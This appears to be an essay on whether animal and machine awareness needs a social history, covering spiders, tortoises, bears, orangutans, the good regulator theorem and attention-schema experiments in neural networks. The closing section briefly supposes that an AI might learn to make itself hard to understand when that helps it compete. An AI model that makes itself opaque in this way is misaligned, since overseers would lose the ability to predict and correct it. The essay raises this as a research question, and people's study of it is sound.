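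Portia shares the two-stage sleep of octopuses. For *Behavioral evidence for two-stage sleep in spiders*, Geiger, Capelle and colleagues (2026) filmed ten spiders overnight and recorded 109 episodes of twitching, leg curling and eye movements, each lasting a little over a minute. Spiders had more of these episodes after fruit flies had disturbed them for a night, which suggests they need this sleep. As with octopuses, the episodes do not show that the spiders dream.

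Clint Sergi and Rafael Rodríguez claim to have direct evidence of experience in a different spider, the western black widow. In *A test for basic animal consciousness through distraction by inward-directed attention* (2025), they compare a distracted spider to a person so lost in thought that they fail to hear their name. A black widow remembers the layout of its web and what it has caught. If something seems to be missing, the spider walks in circles and tugs at the threads. Sergi and Rodríguez vibrated a cricket on the web and found that some spiders searched this way before turning towards the cricket. They infer that these spiders were attending to an internal model of the web, and argue that only subjective experience can produce this kind of distraction.

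The researchers tried to cause the distraction by moving spiders between webs with different layouts, which should have created more mismatches with memory. This did not change how often the distraction occurred, which weakens the evidence that memory caused the searching. Even if memory did cause it, a search routine could block other responses until it had finished. A robot vacuum cleaner that stops to check its map might ignore a new obstacle for the same reason. Attention schema theory also requires a model of attention, which is different from attending to a model of a web.

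Premise A, that the animal is aware, is therefore much harder to defend for Portia than for an octopus. Premise B, that nothing in its life or ancestry called for modelling other minds, looks stronger but has some of the same problems. The trilobite fossils that Andrews and Miller cite may be more relevant to Portia than to octopuses, because trilobites were arthropods, like spiders. A mostly solitary spider may also know its neighbours. Dahl and Cheng (2025), in *Individual recognition in a jumping spider (Phidippus regius)*, report that one such species recognises individuals by sight. eLife, which published the study, considered the evidence solid that the spiders can tell familiar spiders from unfamiliar ones, but was more reserved about individual recognition.

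The objection that predators and prey are other minds also applies to Portia, perhaps more strongly than to octopuses. Portia plucks the threads of a web to control what the resident spider does, varying the signals until one works. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* (2017) describes how Portia waits until one kind of web spider is busy wrapping an insect before approaching. Portia could do both by following learned or inherited rules about how webs shake. But if this behaviour counts as modelling a mind, premise B is false for Portia.

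The 2023 review of working memory argues that spiders, bees, fish and humans all inherited working memory and attention from their last common ancestor. If so, spiders are not an entirely separate test of what attention evolved for. The answer would depend partly on how that ancestor lived, and nobody knows much about its social life.

### Tortoises that learn by watching

Red-footed tortoises hatch from unguarded eggs and grow up without any family. Anna Wilkinson and colleagues (2010) nevertheless found that they can learn from one another how to walk around a fence to reach food. Tortoises failed on their own, but according to *The Matter of Non-Avian Reptile Sentience, and Why It “Matters” to Them* (2020), every tortoise that had watched a trained one succeeded. *Cold-blooded culture?* (2025) adds that the tortoises learned something general about solving the task, not just a particular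 route. Bearded dragons, which are also mostly solitary, learned to open a sliding door after seeing another lizard do so.

It isn't clear how the tortoises learned. Seeing another animal move along the fence might simply have drawn a tortoise's attention to the right place, as may have happened with the octopuses that watched others attack a ball. An animal that can learn from moving objects can also learn from members of its own species, even if its ancestors rarely had the opportunity.

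This supports premise B for octopuses. The tortoises have a similar ability to learn from each other and no obvious social use for it, which makes it less convincing to argue that octopuses learn from other octopuses because they descend from more social animals. Tortoises are not an ideal counterexample, though. Graziano and Webb speculate that reptiles, birds and mammals may have inherited a model of attention from a common ancestor, which might also have used it to track other animals. The evidence that tortoises are aware is also weaker than the evidence for mammals, and learning to walk around a fence adds little to it.

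### Bears and orangutans

Few people doubt that bears feel pain or that orangutans see colours. Adult sun bears mostly live alone, except for mothers with cubs, yet they can copy one another's facial expressions rather precisely. In *Facial Complexity in Sun Bears*, Taylor, Hartmann and colleagues (2019) filmed 22 bears living in groups at a rescue centre in Borneo. During play the bears opened their mouths in two ways, either with the upper front teeth covered or with the muzzle wrinkled and those teeth showing. The researchers examined how a bear responded within a second of seeing its playmate make one of these faces.

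Bears were more likely to open their mouths just after a playmate had done so than at comparable moments when the playmate's mouth was closed. They also tended to match the type of face. When the playmate covered its upper teeth, the responding bear covered its own 72 percent of the time, and when the playmate showed them, the responding bear did the same 82 percent of the time. But the bears responded with an open mouth to only about a fifth of their playmates' expressions, and only 13 of the 22 bears did so.

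The bears spent only about 15 percent of their playing time facing each other, but they made most of their open-mouth expressions then. Taylor and colleagues interpret this as sensitivity to the other bear's attention. Alternatively, a bear may open its mouth when it is about to give a playful bite, which is easier from the front. The bears may copy each other's expressions automatically, as people often do, so the copying doesn't show that they understand each other.

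Taylor and colleagues conclude that sun bears' facial communication can't be an adaptation to a complex social environment, because the bears are mostly solitary in the wild. This conclusion may be too strong, since sun bear mothers often raise two cubs at once, and the cubs depend on them heavily for the first few months. Matching each other's facial expressions could be useful to cubs that play together, or the ability could be left over from more social ancestors.

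American black bears also do well on non-social tasks. Jennifer Vonk and colleagues trained three captive bears to use a touchscreen. *Concept formation in American black bears* (2012) reports that the bears learned to sort pictures into categories and could apply what they had learned to new pictures. In *Bears 'count' too* (2012), Vonk and Michael Beran taught one bear to choose the larger of two groups of dots and the other two to choose the smaller. All three did better than chance even when the group with more dots covered a smaller area, so they were not relying on area alone. Three bears are a very small sample, but their success suggests that an animal does not need to live in a group to learn abstract categories. The puzzle-box results in carnivores also support this conclusion.

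Orangutans are only partly solitary. Adults often travel alone, but a young orangutan stays with its mother for seven years or more. Christopher Krupenye and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, tested orangutans, chimpanzees and bonobos with short films. In one, a man watched somebody in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks. While the man was away, the costumed figure moved to the other haystack and then left. An eye tracker recorded which haystack the apes looked at first when the man returned to search.

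Of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack, 20 looked first at the one where the man wrongly believed the figure to be. With a second film, about a hidden stone, 17 of 22 looked first where the man wrongly believed the stone to be. Only the second result was statistically significant by itself. Most of the apes were chimpanzees or bonobos, so the study provides little separate evidence about orangutans. The apes might also have relied on a rule that people search where they last saw something. The method itself calls for caution, because Louisa Kulke and colleagues (2018) could not replicate most of the looking tests of false belief that they repeated with human adults.

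Fumihiro Kano and colleagues (2019) tested whether apes were following a simple rule, using something like the two-screen test suggested above for cuttlefish. They let some apes discover that a barrier was opaque and others that a similar-looking barrier was transparent from close up. The apes then watched a film in which an object moved while an actor was behind the barrier. Only apes that had found the barrier opaque expected the actor to search in the wrong place. These apes seem to have used their own experience of seeing to predict what the actor knew. If orangutans can do this, they are not counterexamples to the requirement claim, however much time they spend alone.

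### The ancestry problem

Every mammal, even a bear that avoids other bears for most of its life, once depended on its mother for food, as did its ancestors. A mother can respond to a cub's cry without thinking about what the cub feels, so this dependence does not prove that any of them modelled another mind. But a defender of the requirement claim can reasonably say that mammals became aware through caring for their young or living in groups, and that solitary species inherited that awareness. For the same reason, solitary mammals do not refute the origin claim.

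Solitary mammals are more useful for testing the function claim. All living bears are mostly solitary as adults, so their common ancestor probably was too. If awareness were useful only for social life, selection to maintain it would have been weaker in bears, and it might have declined, like the eyes of cave fish. Full awareness in an adult bear would suggest that awareness also helps with something else, such as finding food. Raising cubs again complicates the test, because it could be enough to maintain awareness in both sexes even if only females do it.

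The table compares how well each animal satisfies the two premises.

| Animal | Premise A: it is aware | Premise B: no history of modelling minds | Claims it could test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | Fairly good evidence, especially of pain | Plausible, unless tracking predators and prey counts | Origin, function and requirement |
| *Portia* | Weak; the evidence is mostly of planning and memory | Plausible, with the same exception | Origin, function and requirement |
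| Red-footed tortoise | Moderate, but mostly because it is a vertebrate | Uncertain; no parental care, but it shares distant ancestors with mammals | Function, and possibly the other two |
| Sun bears and black bears | Strong | Doubtful, because mothers raise the cubs | Function |
| Orangutans | Strong | Probably false | Function, weakly, since they still have social lives |

No animal in the table strongly supports both premises, partly because a close relationship to humans strengthens one and weakens the other. People are confident that bears are aware largely because bears are related to us and so have similar brains and behaviour. But the more closely an animal is related to humans, the more likely it is to have inherited awareness from the same social ancestors. Octopuses and spiders avoid that problem because they are only distantly related to us, but that distance also makes it hard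 to tell whether they are aware.

Adding Portia to the argument helps less than one might hope. In the earlier illustration, octopuses had a 0.42 probability of satisfying both premises, which put a ceiling of 0.58 on the requirement claim. Suppose that Portia has a 0.2 probability of being aware and a 0.8 probability of satisfying premise B, and that the two are independent. Its probability of being a counterexample is then 0.16. If the octopus and spider cases are also independent of each other, the ceiling becomes

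(1 − 0.42) × (1 − 0.16) ≈ 0.49

But the cases are probably not independent, because anyone who doubts that octopuses feel pain is likely to have the same doubt about spiders. At the extreme, Portia could be a counterexample only if octopuses were too, and adding the spider would then leave the ceiling at 0.58.

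## Models of attention built for control, in theory and in artificial agents

Researchers who build an artificial agent know everything it has encountered, whereas no one can rule out that an octopus's ancestors tracked the minds of predators. If an agent that has never encountered another agent does better with a model of its own attention, then such a model can be useful without any social purpose, as the later version of attention schema theory predicts.

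Graziano treats it as a basic principle of control engineering that a good control system needs a model of what it controls. He concludes that the human brain must have an attention schema, because it controls attention well. But the best-known theorem behind the principle proves something weaker.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

The theorem comes from a 1970 paper by the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. In their set-up, a system is in some state S, a regulator responds with an action R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. For a heated room, S could be the weather, R the heater's setting and Z the temperature indoors. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising its entropy:

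H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and it grows as the outcomes become more varied. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest regulator that minimises entropy always responds to the same state in the same way. In other words, its action is a function of the system's state:

R = h(S)

The proof is short. Suppose that on cold days the heater sometimes runs on high, which makes the room 20 °C, and sometimes on low, which makes it 16 °C. If 20 °C is the more common temperature overall, always using the high setting on cold days would make the temperature more predictable, so the original heater was not optimal. If both settings produced the same temperature, switching between them would be pointless, and a simpler regulator would use only one.

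"Model" therefore means only that the regulator's actions correspond to states of the system. A pupil that narrows in bright light is a model of brightness in this sense, although it stores no description of light and predicts nothing. The regulator can take the same action in many states, so its "model" can leave out almost everything about the system. The proof also assumes that the regulator can match its action to the system's actual state, so it does not cover regulators with late or unreliable information, which are the ones that a model in the ordinary sense should help most.

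In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved the stronger result that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment. An observer can recover this model from the agent's choices between goals, because those choices depend on how likely the agent takes different events to be. The recovered model is more accurate when the agent is more competent and the goals are longer. An agent that pursues only immediate goals need not have such a model.

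This result seems to favour Graziano's conclusion for animals that use attention in many ways, but only if an animal's own attention is treated as part of its environment. The proof also assumes that the agent can fully observe its environment, and an animal may not be able to fully observe its own attention.

Another 2025 result, by Nathaniel Virgo and colleagues, supports a more cautious view. They showed that whenever an agent succeeds at regulating something, an observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as information arrives. But the observer supplies this interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial. An octopus that controlled its attention well at one task might therefore have no substantial model of that attention. Evidence that it could use its attention for many different goals would be more informative.

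### How a model prevents overshooting

A simple example shows what an ordinary model can add. Suppose an animal's attention is at position 0 and its target is at position 10. The controller can move attention any distance in one step, but its information about attention's position arrives one step late.

A controller without a model receives a report that attention is at 0 and commands a move of +10, which takes attention to the target at 10. At the next step, the late report still gives the position as 0, so the controller commands another +10 and attention overshoots to 20. If the controller continues this way, attention will swing between 0 and 20 indefinitely.

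A controller that keeps track of its own commands can correct the late report:

estimated position = last reported position + commands sent since then

After the first move, its estimate is 0 + 10 = 10, so it sends no further command and attention stays on the target. The example involves no other animal, and the model is very small, much like an efference copy of a command to the eye muscles.

A controller can also avoid overshooting without a model, by moving only a quarter of the reported distance to the target at each step. But after five steps its attention would have reached only about 8.9. The model is useful here because it makes control fast as well as stable, and speed matters as much to a cuttlefish stalking a shrimp as to a baboon watching a rival.

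Graziano and Webb, in *Understanding Consciousness by Building It*, compare attention without an internal model to balancing a stick on your hand with your eyes closed. They predict that attention without awareness will be less stable, as in the experiment in which people's attention to an unseen dot peaked and then dropped. They also predict that it will be easier to disturb, as a second experiment found. People paid only slightly more attention to a bright dot than to a dim one when they were aware of it, but brightness made a much larger difference when they were unaware of it, even 50 milliseconds after the dot appeared.

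However, closing your eyes removes information about the stick rather than a model of it. In the example above, both controllers receive the same late reports and differ only in how they use them. To show that a model helps, an experiment has to separate the effect of lacking a model from the effect of lacking information. The first major simulation of an attention schema did this only partly.

### Agents that play alone

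Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, trained an agent to play catch. A ball falls through a ten-by-ten grid, moving diagonally and then straight down, and the agent has to get a paddle under it within ten steps. The ball is a single black square. Outside a three-by-three window, the other squares turn black or grey at random at every step, so the ball is very hard to find there. This window is the agent's attention. It starts on the ball, and the agent has to keep it there by moving it one square at a time.

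The attention schema was a second grid that showed the window's position and nothing about the ball. The agent was a network with three layers of 200 artificial neurons, which learned by trial and error. It could also use a memory of everything the two grids had shown during the current game. It gained half a point for each step when the window contained the ball and lost half a point for each step when it did not. It gained two points for catching the ball and lost two for missing it.

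After 150,000 training games, the agent scored about 3.5 out of 5 for tracking, meaning it kept the ball in the window for about 8.5 steps out of ten. It caught about 70 percent of the balls, for a catching score of about 0.8. When the researchers blanked the second grid after training, both scores fell sharply. An agent trained to rely on a source of information will do worse without it, so they also trained an agent that never had the second grid. That agent's tracking score reached only about 0.4, or 5.4 steps out of ten.

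It was not obvious beforehand that the agent would need the second grid. The window is the only part of the first grid without noise, so an agent could in principle locate its attention by looking for a clear patch. Wilterson and Graziano point out that the extra inputs might even have slowed learning.

But the second grid is more like a gauge than a model. It gave the agent an accurate, up-to-date reading of its attention, but the agent still had to learn how attention would move and how it was useful. The agent's memory stored what the grids had shown, not the moves it had chosen, so an agent without the second grid could not work out where its attention was by adding up its past moves. The experiment therefore shows that an agent controls its attention better when it has good information about where its attention is, but not that a brain would build a model to get that information.

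In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent would learn to make its own attention schema. They used nearly the same game, but the second grid contained a black square that the agent could move separately from the window. The square started each game in the same place as the window and had no set use after that. The agent had no memory of earlier steps.

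With as much noise as in the original game, the agent's score corresponds to catching about 93 percent of the balls. When the researchers made the square move at random, the figure fell to about 49 percent. An agent trained without the square for a similar time caught about 29 percent. Giving the agent an automatic display of its attention, as in the original experiment, was no better than letting it learn to use the square.

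To find out what the square represented, Piefke and colleagues trained another network to guess the window's position from the square alone. It was right 61 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent by chance. Much of this accuracy came from the game's design, since the square and the window start together and both move down one row per step. Even when the square moved at random, the network was right 40 percent of the time. The rest of the improvement came from how the agent had learned to move the square. Although the square did not copy the window's movements exactly, it helped in locating the window. A network that saw only the main grid was right 60 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for one that also saw the square.

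The square seems to work rather like the running total of commands in the overshoot example. Without a memory, the agent has nowhere else to keep a record of what it has done with its attention. Piefke and colleagues accept that a memory or a larger network might make the square less useful. They also gave the agent only one square and three ways to move it, so they had partly designed the schema themselves. Still, the agent came to represent its own attention with no other agents to deal with and no social ancestors. This is a very thin form of awareness-like modelling.

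The researchers also varied the noise and found that the schema helped most at intermediate levels. With no noise, the agent can see the ball anywhere. When every square outside the window is black, the window stands out. In between, the agent can't easily tell from the scene where its attention is, so a separate record of it helps.

If this result applies to animals, an attention schema should be most useful to those that can shift attention without moving. When a frog turns its eyes, the whole image changes, which is evidence of where its attention has gone, while a purely internal shift leaves less evidence. This fits Graziano and Webb's view that richer schemas go with attention that does not depend on movement. But Piefke and colleagues note that attention in a brain also suppresses signals outside its focus, which might make its position easier to infer and a schema less necessary.

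### Agents that play together

In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) tested whether an attention schema helps agents deal with one another. They compared five designs for agents that work in teams. One had attention but nothing to control it. Three others added a control module, a network that carries information from one step to the next, and placed it before, after or alongside attention. In the fifth, which best matched attention schema theory, the module learned to predict the result of attention and could switch parts of attention on and off.

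The design with the attention schema did best in a game where a team tries to keep wandering ghosts out of its members' sight. Versions in which the module controlled the agent's actions or the output of attention, instead of attention itself, did less well. A version of the schema design also did best when two agents had to clean a maze together. Liu and colleagues call their results preliminary and describe the schema's advantage over the other main designs as marginal.

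They think the results suggest that a model of attention can improve social intelligence. However, an agent can help its team in the ghost game by keeping away from ghosts, without predicting what its teammates will do. The schema might have helped each agent control its own attention without improving its understanding of others. Running the same designs with a single agent would show how much of the advantage depends on having teammates.

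Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, separated the two possible benefits more carefully. They adapted the same schema design to transformers, the type of network behind most current AI. In a transformer, attention is a set of scores that determine how strongly each part of the input affects the processing of the others. Their networks first learned to classify pictures, for example as golf balls or garbage trucks. Some also learned to predict their own attention.

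The researchers then recorded the attention of one network, the sender, while it classified pictures. They scrambled half of the recordings and trained a second network, the receiver, to tell the real ones from the scrambled ones. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without schema |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender with schema** | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| **Sender without schema** | 54.6% | 52.8% |

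A schema in the sender helped much more than one in the receiver, which helped mainly when the sender had one too. Farrell and colleagues suggest that a network that learns to predict its own attention makes that attention more regular, and so easier for others to read. They cite earlier work by Premakumar and colleagues, in which networks that learned to predict their own internal activity became simpler.

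There may be a less interesting explanation. Besides predicting attention, the schema design sets some attention scores to zero. The pattern of zeros could make scrambled recordings easier to spot, whether or not the network models itself. The researchers could test this with senders that set scores to zero in the same way but never learn to predict their attention.

They also had pairs of networks colour in a picture together. On each turn, both networks chose squares to paint without knowing the other's choice. They shared a reward that grew with the number of newly painted pixels and shrank when their choices overlapped:

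reward = 0.5 × new pixels / (1 + 1.7 × overlapping pixels)

Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned an average of 2.04, mixed pairs 1.91, and pairs without schemas 1.76. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema gradually painted more pixels, while its partner kept painting few. The researchers infer that the network with the schema had become easier to predict, so its partner could paint more without causing overlaps.

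When the networks worked alone, the schema made no significant difference to how well they classified pictures (p = 0.73) or switched to a new pair of categories (p = 0.46). Farrell and colleagues conclude that the benefits are specific to judging and predicting attention, but they also warn against relying on null results. The estimated power of these tests was only 0.06 and 0.11, so the tests would rarely have detected effects as small as the ones observed.

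### Why the results pull apart

In simulations, an attention schema was nearly indispensable to a lone agent tracking a ball but gave no measurable benefit to a lone network classifying pictures. The difference between the tasks probably explains much of this apparent contradiction. The ball-tracking agent has to steer its attention from one step to the next and can lose track of it. The classifying network works out its attention afresh for each picture, so it has little to steer and nothing to lose track of. If an attention schema is for controlling attention over time, picture classification is a poor test of its benefits.

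*Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) complicates the explanation because it reports gains in picture classification, a task that involved no other agent. Its module takes a transformer's attention scores, matches them to a limited set of stored patterns, and adds the reconstructed scores to the originals. The researchers regard the stored patterns as attention schemas. Networks with the module learned faster and classified pictures more accurately than the same transformer without it.

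The gains varied widely. In one test, a network had to determine either whether three clusters of dots formed an equilateral triangle or whether most dots were in the upper half of the picture, depending on a task label. The module raised accuracy from 78.7 to 96.7 percent. On a set of eye disease tasks, the best version of the module raised accuracy only from 83.44 to 83.46 percent, and another version lowered it to 75.6. The researchers tried up to three versions per dataset, and the best one varied by dataset, which makes the improvements look more consistent than they were.

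The patterns seemed to reflect what the network was doing. They differed significantly between photographs of everyday objects and of house numbers, but not between eye diseases, where the pictures were similar. This is some evidence that the module represents kinds of attention. But the module is trained to reconstruct the current attention scores, not to predict the next ones, so it is closer to a summary of attention than to a model of how attention behaves. The module also adds processing capacity, and forcing scores into a few patterns could help by removing noise. A module of the same size that did something unrelated to attention would be a fairer comparison than no module.

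| Study | What served as the schema | Effect on an agent alone | Effect on dealing with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilterson and Graziano | A display of where attention is | Large | Not tested |
| Piefke and colleagues | A square that the agent learned to move | Large, especially with intermediate noise | Not tested |
| Liu and colleagues | A network that predicts attention and switches parts of it off | Not tested | Small and preliminary |
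| Farrell and colleagues | Much the same, in a transformer | None detected, but the tests were weak | Better at reading others, and much easier to read |
| Saxena and colleagues | A set of stored attention patterns | From negligible to large | Not tested |

The studies also disagree because "schema" means something different in most of them. A display of attention, a prediction of attention and a summary of attention could help with different tasks. The studies are not fully independent, since Graziano worked on two of them and Dianbo Liu worked on both the 2023 study of teams and the 2025 study of stored patterns. Piefke and colleagues worked separately from both groups and found the same benefit with a different learning method, which is the closest result to a replication. The 2025 study extends the idea to new tasks but does not repeat any of the earlier experiments.

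To compare the control and social benefits directly, researchers could train the same agents to track a ball alone and with a partner whose attention they needed to predict. Some agents would learn a schema, and others would have an equally large module trained to predict something else, such as the background colour. All would receive the same information about their attention. If the schema helped only when agents had partners, that would count against the later version of attention schema theory. If it helped just as much when they worked alone, that would contradict the social theories' claim that modelling attention is useful only in social settings.

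### Usefulness, history and experience

Even a clear result for lone agents would not show why animals first evolved a model of attention. A simulation can show that such a model would have been useful to a solitary hunter, but not that solitary hunters evolved one, or that they did so before some other animal evolved one to follow its neighbours. The same limitation applies to the social benefits that Farrell and colleagues found.

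The simulations also make a schema easier to acquire than it would be through evolution, where each small step would have to bring more benefit than burden. Wilterson and Graziano supplied their agent with a display of its attention, whereas an animal would have to grow and feed the neurons for one. Both ball-tracking studies also rewarded the agent directly for keeping its attention on the ball, but an animal would benefit only from the catch. Piefke and colleagues found that an agent could learn without the tracking reward, but after 80,000 rounds of training it caught only about 81 percent of the balls. The agent in the main experiment, which received the reward, did better in fewer than 6,000 rounds.

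A useful schema also differs from experience. The schema in the ball game is a grid of black and grey squares, and few people would think that adding it made the agent feel anything. Graziano need not think so either, because on his theory only a sufficiently rich model amounts to awareness. An agent could therefore be a counterexample to the claim that models of attention need a social history without being one to the requirement claim, which is about awareness.

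The agent built by Piefke and colleagues did well with a schema that gave it only partial information about its attention. If brains also manage with partial information, and awareness draws on the attention schema, people may be aware of less about their own attention than the theory's examples suggest. An octopus that needed only partial information might be aware of even less about its own.

### Why language models are a poor solitary case

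A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is solitary in the sense that it has no mate, mother or group. But it learns by predicting text that people wrote, and people write constantly about what others notice, want and believe. Keeping track of which characters have seen the knife, for example, helps it predict the next sentence of a detective story. If a language model turned out to have a model of attention, it may well have learned it from such text. The text therefore creates the same problem for a test of social theories as the social ancestors of a solitary bear.

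Language models also undermine the most obvious test for awareness, which is whether a system says it is aware. Graziano and Webb imagine a robot that says it is aware of an apple because it has a model of its own attention. A language model can produce the same sentence by imitating what people have written. Researchers would have to look inside the system to find out whether the claim depended on a model of its attention.

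Graziano does not think current language models qualify. According to *Michael Graziano*, PRISM's summary of a podcast interview with him, he believes they have some of the necessary pieces, especially in how they represent concepts, but lack the stable, automatic self-models that people have. The ball-tracking agents are far less capable, but they are better examples of solitary agents because they learned only from squares on a grid and points in a game.

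### Would an aware machine care about others?

In the same interview, Graziano argues that people are building sociopathic machines. He thinks that theory of mind and models of the self could make AI cooperative rather than merely compliant. He also thinks conscious AI would probably be safer than "zombie AI", which would be intelligent but not conscious.

If a model of attention can develop purely to help a system control its own attention, then a machine could have a rich one, and be aware in Graziano's sense, without caring about anyone. Octopuses eat one another, so if they are aware, they may already be an example of awareness without concern for others.

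Graziano could reply that he would build in theory of mind as well as self-models. But understanding others is not the same as caring about them either. A pickpocket, for example, has to know what his victim is attending to. The networks that coloured in pictures together avoided each other's pixels because they shared a reward. The schema helped them earn that reward but did not give them the shared goal.

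In Graziano's own experiments, the closest thing to an answer is that networks with an attention schema became easier for other networks to predict. This could make an AI safer even if it cared about no one, because people could more easily see what it was about to do. Farrell and colleagues think that being easy to understand helps in cooperation but is probably a disadvantage in competition. A machine that gained from being hard to understand might therefore learn to become so. One small network recognising another's attention patterns is also very different from people understanding the intentions of a powerful AI.

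Researchers could use the colouring game to test how far the benefit depends on cooperation. They could give each network its own score and let it gain points by painting where its partner was about to paint. If networks with a schema remained easy to predict even when this lost them points, Graziano's proposal would look more promising. If they became harder to predict and used their own predictions to block their partners, the schema would only have made them better competitors.
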